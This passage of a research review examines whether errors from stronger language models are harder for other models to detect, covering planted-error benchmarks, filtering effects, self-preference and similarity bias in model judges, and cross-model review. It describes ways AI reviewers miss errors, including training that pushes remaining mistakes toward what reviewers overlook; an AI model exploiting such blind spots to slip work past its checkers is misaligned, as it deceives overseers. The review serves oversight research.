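| 0.67 | 31% | 17% | −0.76 |

If the ratings had an AUROC of about 0.62, filtering would reproduce the gap of −0.49 even if the generators did not differ. So filtering could explain the gap without unusually good ratings. But the ratings would have to predict what the other detectors will miss, and the AUROC of 0.67 measures how well GPT-5's ratings predicted its own wrong answers. Li and colleagues also asked about difficulty for students, which is not what FLAWS asked. The calculation also leaves out the search, so it shows only that the effect of filtering could be large enough to produce the gap.

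**Evidence from the kinds of error.** The published counts allow one more check on the ratings. This table gives, for the four most common kinds of error before filtering, the share that each model rated hard enough and the share of the remaining errors that it then found in its search:

| Kind of error | Gemini: rated hard enough | Gemini: found in search | GPT-5: rated hard enough | GPT-5: found in search |
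|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 87% | 44% | 25% | 63% |
| Algorithm or proof | 83% | 61% | 26% | 53% |
| Incorrect or incomplete analysis | 75% | 33% | 15% | 34% |
| Implementation | 90% | 33% | 4% | 39% |

GPT-5 was most likely to reject errors of implementation and analysis as too easy. But Gemini found those two kinds least often in its search, and its ratings had removed only a tenth of its implementation errors beforehand. GPT-5 also found fewer errors of these two kinds, although its ratings may have left only the hardest ones to look for. GPT-5 rejected 96% of its implementation errors, which reduced their share from 24% of its valid errors to 6% of its final set. If implementation errors are relatively hard to find, this made the set easier.

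This is evidence against using the ratings to tell which kinds of error are easy, but they may still separate easy from hard errors within a kind. The two models may also have used the "implementation" category differently. GPT-5 put 2,186 errors in it and Gemini 200, so GPT-5's could include many cruder errors.

GPT-5's strictness probably accounts for some of the gap and could account for all of it. The catch rate on the errors filtered out by the ratings would be much stronger evidence, and a later section describes an experiment to measure it.

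### What filtering did to other benchmarks

Researchers have filtered easy items out of benchmarks for years. The most thorough study of the side effects is *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, by Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021). They used 18 models, one at a time, to filter the test sets of four language tasks. Two involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the other two are multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

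Phang and colleagues filtered with an adapted version of AFLite. The filtering model first turns every example into a list of numbers that represents its content. AFLite then trains 64 simple classifiers on these lists, each using a random portion of the training examples, and uses them to predict the answers to the test examples. It removes every test example that at least three quarters of the classifiers get right. It also removes the most predictable training examples, trains new classifiers on the rest, and repeats the process until few easy training examples remain. Like the FLAWS search, AFLite measures how easy an example is by performance, rather than by asking a model to rate it.

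Filtering with stronger models lowered the scores of nearly all the models tested. On MNLI, one of the two sentence tasks, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the filtering model got stronger, perhaps because strong and weak models find different examples easy. The overall drop in scores implies that a FLAWS set filtered by GPT-5 could be harder for all five detectors than one filtered by Gemini 2.5 Pro, even if both models had started from the same errors.

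The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filtering model. Phang and colleagues point out that some reordering is expected when all the scores are close to chance, because a few lucky answers can move a model up several places. In FLAWS, by contrast, the five detectors rank in the same order on both sets.

Models did especially badly on test sets they had been used to filter. Almost all fell in the ranking, often by several places, and none rose. The same seemed to happen when people wrote questions to defeat a particular model. RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, scored clearly below chance on two sets of questions written to fool it, while most other models scored near chance.

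**Filtering also selected disputed examples.** Five people had labelled each example in the two sentence tasks. On average, 88% of them agreed with the official answer in the full test sets, but only 73% did in the sets filtered with the strongest model. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A filter would class all three as hard. Wrong labels can have a large effect on measured accuracy. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected errors in the wording or official answers of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. The corrections raised the accuracy of eight models on those questions by 30 to 40 percentage points on average.

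Most of GPT-5's errors appear to be valid, even though a strict filter could have filled the set with invalid ones, which no detector could be expected to find. Xi and colleagues checked detection in detail on 29 papers and checked 30 more for validity alone. Over all 59 papers, 57 of GPT-5's errors were valid (97%) and 53 of Gemini's (90%). The invalid ones restated an assumption or a limitation that the paper already contained. With the larger sample, the plausible upper limit for the share of invalid errors in the GPT-5 set falls from about 18% to about 12%. The difference in validity between the generators could be due to chance, but if it is real, removing the invalid errors would make the gap slightly wider.

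*SciReview* bases its difficulty levels on several frontier models rather than one. Human experts planted the errors, so no model was used to select from its own. Ovcharov also recommends filtering with models from several developers and accepting that fewer items will remain. Phang and colleagues thought that combining filtering models might reduce the extra disadvantage to any one of them, but they expected that it would not solve the problem of disputed examples.

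### Did each model suffer more from its own filter?

If filtering in FLAWS worked as it did for Phang and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro should each do unusually badly on their own errors. A model's low score on its own set may only mean that the set is hard for every model, so the check needs other models for comparison. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) made such a comparison for automatically built tests of secure programming. It used different models to build two sets of tests, then compared each group of builders with models that had built neither. It found no systematic bias, but it was checking for favouritism in building the tests, not the effect of filtering out easy items.

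FLAWS has two generators, so each one's errors can be compared with the other's. At k = 10, GPT-5 catches 44.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 30.9% of its own, a change of −0.56 in log-odds. Gemini 2.5 Pro catches 23.4% of its own errors and 13.6% of GPT-5's, a change of −0.66. Xi and colleagues report the catch rates but not the log-odds changes, which are calculated here.

Extra harm from a model's own filter would make GPT-5's fall larger than Gemini's, because GPT-5 is moving to the set it filtered and Gemini is moving away from the set it filtered. GPT-5's fall is instead smaller by about 0.10. If all the verdicts are independent, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.27, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.6.

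The check shows no sign of extra harm, but the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate amount. Some harm could also be hidden if models recognise their own errors better than other models' errors, since the two effects would partly cancel. The check has little bearing on whether filtering caused the gap between the generators. Filtering out errors that every detector finds easy would lower all five catch rates by similar amounts in log-odds, which is the pattern in FLAWS.

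## Are the unprompted errors of stronger models harder to detect?

Xi and colleagues asked their models for subtle errors and then had them filter out the ones that were easy to detect. A model that tries to solve a problem and gets it wrong does neither, so unprompted errors are a useful second test. Zhou and colleagues compared such errors across 15 models. The better a model was at solving the problems, the smaller the share of its errors that the detectors caught.

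### Fifteen models checking each other

Zhou and colleagues used a crossed design, in which each of 15 models checked the answers of all 15, including its own. Fourteen are open models from Alibaba, Meta, Google and Mistral, with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the other is GPT-4o. The study used 2,347 mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions that require reasoning about short texts or graduate-level science. All have a known answer, so programs could mark the solutions.

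Each generator attempted every problem 64 times, and its strength was the share of attempts it got right. The detectors judged eight of those attempts per problem, half correct and half incorrect where possible. They saw the problem and the attempt but not the official answer, and had to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict.

A weak model gets many easy problems wrong that a strong one almost always solves, so comparing all their errors would also mean comparing different problems. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues calculated catch rates only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. They drew one wrong answer per generator for each problem, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

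Catch rates were lower for stronger generators in all three areas and for nearly all detectors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's catch rate fell from 0.68 on Llama-3.1-8B's errors to 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's. This drop of 2.34 in log-odds is nearly five times the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in FLAWS. The trend in mathematics also held for the much larger Qwen3-235B, and under two other sets of instructions, one of which told the detector to solve the problem itself first.

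The drop from 0.68 to 0.17 probably overstates the effect of strength, because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, while Llama-3.1-8B is from another developer. Similarity between the models can't explain the whole trend, though, since GPT-4o's catch rate also fell sharply as the generators got stronger. Detectors also accepted slightly more of the stronger models' right answers, so they may be more likely to accept any answer from these models, whether right or wrong. A later section examines this possibility.

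Zhou and colleagues also tested two reasoning models as detectors, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, in a mode where they write out long reasoning before answering. Both still caught fewer errors from stronger generators, but their catch rates seem to have fallen to middling levels rather than to the low levels of the ordinary detectors.

One difference was that the reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems, while the ordinary detectors' catch rates showed no clear relation to difficulty. Longer reasoning may explain this, but so could the mix of errors, because the analysis pooled all the generators and the wrong answers to easy problems come mostly from weak ones. The reasoning models served only as detectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether long reasoning makes a generator's remaining errors harder to catch.

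### Contradictions and coherent mistakes

Zhou and colleagues explain the trend by saying that weak models contradict themselves, while strong models tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. They illustrate this with the two wrong solutions to the primes problem, in which Llama-3.1-8B got a probability of 1 and GPT-4o got 25/36.

Llama gave probabilities for three cases and wrote that one of them produces an odd sum, but then concluded that an odd sum was impossible. A detector can reject the solution for this contradiction without knowing anything about primes.

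GPT-4o's solution has no such contradiction. Its only mistake is leaving out the case in which both people choose 2, so a detector must think of that case itself to catch the error. The comparison is a little unfair to the detector checking GPT-4o's solution, because Llama's solution listed that pair. When checking Llama's version, Qwen2.5-72B could get the right answer by adding two of the three probabilities already given.

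The six models that Park and colleagues tested also detected a larger share of contradictions (70% to 94%) than of omissions (30% to 68%). The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the difference isn't confined to old or small models.

To see whether the primes example was typical, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, check 98,782 wrong answers for "surface-level" errors. It checked separately for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and a missing final answer. They told it that a solution with a missing case or a wrong assumption could still be consistent, so GPT-4o's solution to the primes problem should pass. The share of wrong answers with a surface-level error fell as the generators got stronger.

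This analysis depends heavily on labels from GPT-4.1-mini, which Zhou and colleagues don't report checking against human labels. To produce them, GPT-4.1-mini had to find flaws in other models' work, which is the ability in question. If models overlook more flaws in strong generators' work, GPT-4.1-mini would report fewer surface-level errors there even if the true number were the same.

Strong generators make fewer surface-level errors and detectors catch fewer of their mistakes, but this does not show that the first causes the second, because many other things also change with generator strength. A more direct test would compare catch rates on a single generator's wrong answers with and without surface-level errors. If the explanation is right, the answers without surface-level errors should be much harder to catch, and catch rates should differ less between generators within each group.

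Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested coherence by experiment, although with planted errors. They took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems, written by two small Qwen3.5 models, and had a program edit them. One edit changed only the final answer. Another replaced the correct value with the same wrong number wherever it appeared, so that the reasoning seemed to support the wrong answer. A third changed a number in the middle of the solution and left the final answer correct. These are the shares that three detectors accepted:

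| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer carried through | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The two larger detectors accepted a wrong answer more often when the reasoning agreed with it, as Zhou and colleagues' explanation predicts. R1-distill, an older model with 8 billion parameters, accepted a wrong answer less often when the reasoning agreed with it, but it accepted most wrong answers anyway.

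Every row used the same problems and original solutions, so differences between generators can't explain these results. But the effect is modest compared with the gap between generators. Carrying the wrong answer through the solution multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.5 for V4-Flash and 2.3 for Qwen3.6, whereas Qwen2.5-72B's odds of acceptance were about ten times as high for errors from Qwen3-32B as for errors from Llama-3.1-8B. An early mistake that a model then reasons from might be harder to catch than these edits, because replacing a number everywhere leaves calculations that no longer work.

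### What shared problems leave uncontrolled

Zhou and colleagues matched the problems but not the mistakes, and they counted each shared problem equally, whether the strong model got it wrong in 2 of its 64 attempts or in 60. In ordinary use, most of a model's errors come from problems that it usually gets wrong. If errors on those problems are harder to detect than rare slips, the equal weighting makes a strong model's typical error look easier to detect than it is.

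Another difficulty is that the shared problems are the ones that even the best generator sometimes fails. Some of these may be ambiguous or have a wrong official answer, like the disputed examples that survived filtering in Phang and colleagues' study. When the official answer is wrong, a strong model is more likely to give the correct one. The scoring then counts that correct answer as an error, and counts a detector that accepts it as having missed an error.

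The size of this effect depends on how many official answers are wrong. Suppose a tenth are wrong and a detector flags 60% of real errors and 5% of right answers. Suppose also that, on the problems with wrong official answers, the strong generator gives the truly correct answer 90% of the time and the weak one 30%. The measured catch rates would be 55% for the strong generator and 58% for the weak one, even though their real errors are equally easy to catch. Wrong official answers could therefore add a few points to the gap, but they would have to be very common to cause a fall from 68% to 17%.

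The more important difference is which wrong answers the models give. A weak model can get a problem wrong in many ways, some of them careless. A strong model avoids most of these errors, so the few it still makes may be the most tempting ones, which the detector is also likely to make. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports a similar distinction. Detectors could often find a broken step in a chemistry derivation without expert knowledge, but they had more trouble catching an answer based on a confident false belief, because they had to know the relevant facts themselves.

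A difference in the mix of errors could account for a very large gap. Suppose that Qwen2.5-72B catches 80% of careless errors and 15% of tempting ones, regardless of which model makes them. Its catch rates of 68% for Llama-3.1-8B's errors and 17% for Qwen3-32B's would follow if 82% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors were careless but only 3% of Qwen3-32B's were. The stronger model's errors would then be harder to detect only because more of them were tempting, and its fluent presentation would have no effect.

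Comparing solutions that reach the same wrong answer to the same problem could separate the effect of which mistakes a model makes from the effect of how it presents them. For the primes problem, one could compare solutions by Llama and GPT-4o that both end in 25/36. If detectors caught both models' solutions equally often, the difference in mistakes would explain the gap. If they still caught fewer of GPT-4o's, its presentation would matter too. Zhou and colleagues' data should contain many such matches, since it has 64 attempts per model on each problem.

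If strong models' errors go undetected because they are well presented, it might help to hide the reasoning and have the detector solve the problem independently. But if they are simply easy mistakes to make, the detector may make them too, even when it works alone. Stronger models' errors were still harder to detect when Zhou and colleagues told the detector to solve the problem first. This fits the second explanation, but the detector could still see the other model's solution as it worked.

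### When a model filters its own errors

A model that checks its work while answering acts much like the search step in FLAWS, except that it can correct the errors it finds. Lu and colleagues suggest that some newer models gain little from checking their own finished answers because they have often already checked them while answering.

An invented example shows how such checking changes the catch rate. Models A and B each attempt 1,000 problems and make the same 200 errors in their first drafts, 100 careless and 100 tempting. A submits its drafts unchanged, while B rereads its drafts and corrects 80 of the careless errors and 10 of the tempting ones. As before, the detector catches 80% of careless errors and 15% of tempting ones.

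| | Careless errors left | Tempting errors left | Catch rate | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 48% | 105 |
| Model B | 20 | 90 | 27% | about 80 |

B's errors are harder to detect in ordinary use as well as in the test, because anyone who uses B gets the answers that remain after its own checking. The filter in FLAWS is different, because Xi and colleagues applied it and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't normally use it. The effect of filtering should be attributed to the generator only if the filter also operates when people use that generator. If a model can answer with or without long reasoning, a fair test should treat the two modes as separate generators.

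Fewer errors can escape even when the catch rate is lower. The detector misses fewer of B's errors than of A's because B makes fewer in total. Zhou and colleagues found something comparable when GPT-4o checked the answers of two Google models to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Before checking, Gemma-2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma-2-9B. Among the answers that GPT-4o accepted, it was still 2.5 points more accurate, so checking helped the weaker model more.

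Self-checking during the answer probably explains only a small part of Zhou and colleagues' trend. They ran the Qwen3 generators without long reasoning, and Qwen3-4B's solutions averaged 551 tokens (word fragments), not much more than GPT-4o's 482 on the same 181 problems, which leaves little room for extensive rechecking.

Training can also filter out easily noticed errors before a model sees the problem. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that when developers train models to produce work that human reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. They are writing about research done by AI systems, but the same reasoning applies when the reviewer is a model.

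This is a theoretical argument about what training should do, but there is some related evidence. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training models with automated checkers, reports that checkers that are themselves trained models become less accurate as training changes the model they check. If the model learns to avoid the errors that its checker catches, the remaining errors will be harder for that checker to detect, although a different checker might still detect them easily.

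*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that detection also depends on which models' answers the detector was trained on. The detectors had to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model. On olympiad-style mathematics, detectors trained on the answers of weaker, mostly older models did worse on the answers of stronger ones. When detectors were trained on the stronger models' answers instead, they did worse on the weaker models' answers. A strong model's errors may therefore be hard to detect partly because the detector hasn't trained on answers like that model's.

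### Evidence from newer models

The 15 generators Zhou and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the full crossed experiment with models from 2026. Some later work already treats the result as settled. For example, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) uses it in a mathematical account of what happens when several detectors check an answer in turn.

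*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication with stronger generators, though it isn't fully independent because it shares two authors with the original study. Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions, mostly proofs. They kept 200 solutions, and experts spent more than 500 hours judging the 1,860 steps in them. The same three models then served as detectors and judged every step.

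All three caught the largest share of wrong steps in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, which had solved only 4 of its 72 problems completely. That agrees with Zhou and colleagues. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, even though GPT-5 was the strongest generator and produced more fully correct solutions than Gemini.

This is the reverse of the order in FLAWS, where GPT-5's planted errors were harder to detect. A model that plants subtler errors on request doesn't necessarily make subtler ones by accident. The two studies are only loosely comparable, though, because one used machine-learning papers and the other used olympiad solutions.

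Pandit and colleagues' figures also have weaknesses. The researchers don't restrict the comparison to problems that all three models got wrong. They also count every step that relies on an earlier mistake as wrong, so one early mistake can add many wrong steps. If a detector notices the first mistake and rejects everything after it, it will be credited with catching all of those steps. Errors would then appear easier to detect in a generator whose mistakes come early than in one whose mistakes come late.

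Detectors have also changed since Zhou and colleagues' experiment, and some of the newer ones seem to use a generator's reasoning to find its mistakes. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed detectors either an answer alone or the answer with the reasoning behind it. On 500 factual questions answered by Qwen3-8B, the reasoning raised the share of wrong answers that another copy of Qwen3-8B accepted from 50% to 86%. It lowered the share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted from 29% to 8%. (These rates are calculated from the shares of all answers that Tu and colleagues report.)

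By contrast, reasoning from the stronger generator in that study, DeepSeek-V3.1, made all the detectors, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, more likely to accept wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was plausible and well organised even when the answer was wrong, which matches Zhou and colleagues' account of strong generators. However, the detectors had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, and might have accepted fewer wrong answers if they had been able to reason.

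There are signs that the strongest recent detectors can resist being misled by plausible explanations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models judged answers to questions that involve images. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the average rejection rate by about 13 percentage points. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation. As detectors improve, coherent reasoning may therefore do less to hide a strong model's errors, although this resistance would not help a detector that is prone to the same error.

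## Do models miss errors that resemble their own?

A detector that would have made the same mistake is poorly suited to catching it. If models often share mistakes, the difficulty of detecting an error depends on the pairing of generator and detector, and a model's errors may seem hard to detect only because the detector was a similar model.

### Hard for every detector, or only for one?

Suppose that models A and B each check their own errors and each other's. Here are two invented sets of catch rates:

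| Detector | Case 1: A's errors | Case 1: B's errors | Case 2: A's errors | Case 2: B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

In case 1, B's errors are harder for both detectors to catch. In case 2, neither model's errors are harder overall, but each model is worse at catching its own errors than the other's. Using a different detector would help in case 2 but not in case 1. A study with B as its only detector couldn't tell the cases apart, because B catches 60% of A's errors and 40% of its own in both.

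Statisticians call the pattern in case 1 a main effect of the generator, and the pattern in case 2 an interaction between generator and detector. The additive regression from FLAWS has no interaction, but it needs only one more term:

log-odds of detection = constant + β (detector) + γ (generator) + δ (own-model pairs only)

With two models, δ is half the difference between the summed log-odds of the two own-model pairs and the summed log-odds of the two mixed pairs. It is 0 in case 1. In case 2 it is −0.81, which means a model's odds of catching an error are less than half as high if the error is its own. For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in FLAWS, δ is +0.05 (half of the 0.10 difference calculated earlier), which is too small to distinguish from 0.

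### Own-model, same-family and cross-family checking

In their main analysis, Lu and colleagues compared the three kinds of pair using 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters, from four families (Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek). The models answered questions from nine datasets, on topics including Sudoku, matrix multiplication, competition mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. They also judged answers, reasoning before each verdict.

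Models that were better at solving the problems missed more errors in their own answers and in answers from models in the same family, but slightly fewer in answers from other families. Lu and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards accepting wrong answers from themselves and their own family.

But generator strength could produce the same pattern. In an own-model pair, the detector is also the generator, so a stronger detector means a stronger generator, and Zhou and colleagues found that nearly all detectors catch fewer of a strong generator's errors. In cross-family pairs, weak and strong detectors check roughly the same mix of generators. Suppose that replacing a weak model with a strong one raises the log-odds of detection by 0.5 when the model is the detector and lowers them by 1 when it is the generator. The log-odds would then fall by 0.5 in own-model pairs and rise by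 0.5 in cross-family pairs, even if δ were 0.

The comparison also counts pairs of DeepSeek and Qwen2.5 models as cross-family, even though its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. If related models do miss the same kinds of errors, this labeling would make the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs look smaller than it is.

Lu and colleagues also compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions, which lack the later training that improves reasoning. When checking their own answers, the trained models raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. They were considerably more useful for checking answers from other model families.

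In own-model pairs, training changed the generator as well as the detector, which may explain why training appears to harm own-model checking while helping cross-family checking. Qwen3 solved far more problems after training, so its remaining errors were probably harder for any detector to find. Having the base and trained models check the same set of answers would separate the two effects. Lu and colleagues' data should allow this, since every model checked answers from the same generators.

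A reasoning model may also be bad at checking its own finished answers because it has already checked its work while writing them. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for signs of self-checking, such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". They found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama3's and Qwen2.5's. The count is crude, because a model can write "wait" without finding anything, but the difference is very large.

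When a model checks its own work, it removes the errors it can recognise. Another copy of the model would probably miss most of the remaining errors, though a different model might catch them. This would be a real interaction between the model that made the errors and the one looking for them, and it could occur even if the detector had no preference for reasoning like its own.

### Does similarity itself matter?

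To study similarity, Lu and colleagues took the three smallest models from each family, which gave 24 same-family pairs and 108 cross-family pairs. A separate model converted every solution into a list of numbers representing its content. They measured the similarity of two models by the cosine similarity between their lists, averaged over all the problems. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match, with a maximum of 1. In both same-family and cross-family pairs, detectors accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions were more similar to their own. The analysis left out own-model pairs, which provide only one data point per model.

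This measure includes correct solutions as well as wrong ones, so two models that solve most problems correctly will probably look similar even if their few errors have nothing in common. Strong generators' errors are harder to catch regardless of similarity, so the generator's strength could again be the real reason models miss them.

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different measure of similarity, the average log-likelihood that the detector assigned to each token of the generator's solution. A high value means the text was predictable to the detector. They subtracted each generator's average across all the detectors, because some solutions are predictable to any model. The subtraction also removes most of the problem with generator strength. A generator whose errors every detector misses no longer gets a higher similarity score for that reason, so it can't create the trend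 by itself.

The trend remained. When the adjusted log-likelihood was 0.1 higher, the miss rate was about 5 percentage points higher in cross-family pairs and about 2 points higher in same-family pairs. This is better evidence for an interaction than the comparison of the three kinds of pair, but it still doesn't control for differences between detectors. A detector that assigns higher likelihoods to all text might also accept more answers of every kind.

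### How often do models make the same mistake?

A detector can check an answer by solving the problem independently and comparing results. It then misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. For example, if it fails on half of the problems the generator got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those failures, it will miss 30% of the errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

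Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because exam questions often have one wrong option that is more tempting than the rest, and unrelated models may all choose it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Errors like these would be hard for most detectors to catch, so they belong with the main effect.

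Kim and colleagues also used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by another 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same answer 13.5 points more often, when both were wrong, than two average models did. Two strong models from rival companies can therefore agree on wrong answers more often than two average models from the same company.

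Kim and colleagues tested how shared errors affect grading by using one model's answers as the answer key for the other models. This judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own.

**A similarity measure that allows for accuracy.** Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

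CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each model assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65.3% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42.

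Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without the official answers. They measured similarity between models with CAPA, using the same questions in multiple-choice form. Every judge accepted more answers from models that were more similar to it. The correlation between similarity and the share of answers accepted averaged 0.84. After controlling for the accuracy of the answering models, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

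These results don't fully isolate an interaction between generator and judge either. A generator that makes common mistakes will be similar to all nine judges, and all nine will tend to accept those mistakes. Because Goel and colleagues analysed each judge separately, the correlations could arise without any judge especially favouring the models that resemble it. Comparing the nine judges' verdicts on the same generator would show whether the judges most similar to it were the most lenient. Goel and colleagues also note that they have not shown similarity to be the cause, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

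They did find, as Kim and colleagues had, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Average similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. If this trend has continued, choosing a detector from another developer offers less protection now than it did with weaker models.

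### Errors presented as the model's own

A model may also let an error pass because of where the error appears in a conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the error was the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected the statement when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

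Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and calculates it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model still reached the right final answer. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and three sets of arithmetic and mathematics problems. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovered from 60% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only 21% of the same errors in its own reply. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

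These errors weren't really the model's own, since every model received the same text. The experiment changed the error's context but not its origin, so it measures something different from δ. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* wrongly cites the 64.5% as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking. In Lu and colleagues' study, the detectors received every answer as a student's work to grade, so Tsui's effect can't explain the results for own-model pairs.

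The blind spot is also fairly easy to reduce. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average. Training one small Llama model further on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which included corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui suggests that ordinary training data causes the blind spot because it consists mostly of polished answers without corrections.

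Tsui also tested errors that models had made unprompted. When shown these errors as someone else's work, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving an error to the user's message helps when the model knows the right answer, as it does with 1 + 1. For most of the mistakes it makes unprompted, the model either doesn't know the right answer or still fails to use what it knows.

### Does a second model catch more?

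The most direct evidence that another model can notice what the generator doesn't comes from Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. They didn't ask the second model for a verdict. They gave it the question and the answer, and measured how surprising it found the answer's tokens, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens)

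On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's perplexity separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on answers from OLMo-3-7B, a model of the same size from another developer, had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.60 for OLMo's own perplexity.

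A generator usually gives the answer it finds most likely, so its own perplexity is a weak indicator of whether that answer is right. But Qwen2.5-7B also answered more questions correctly than OLMo (72% against 56%). Across the MMLU pairs, Gorbett and Jana found no relation between the accuracy gap and the AUROC, although 15 pairs are too few to rule one out. The advantage also depends on the task. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3-8B, the generator's own perplexity did better (0.89) than Qwen2.5-7B's (0.77).

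*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether one more review helps more when it comes from the same model or from another. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean (ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the documents under ten sets of conditions, in 900 sessions.

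One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%). The difference is 14 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0). The Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews had only 35 errors in common, so the two models found partly different errors.

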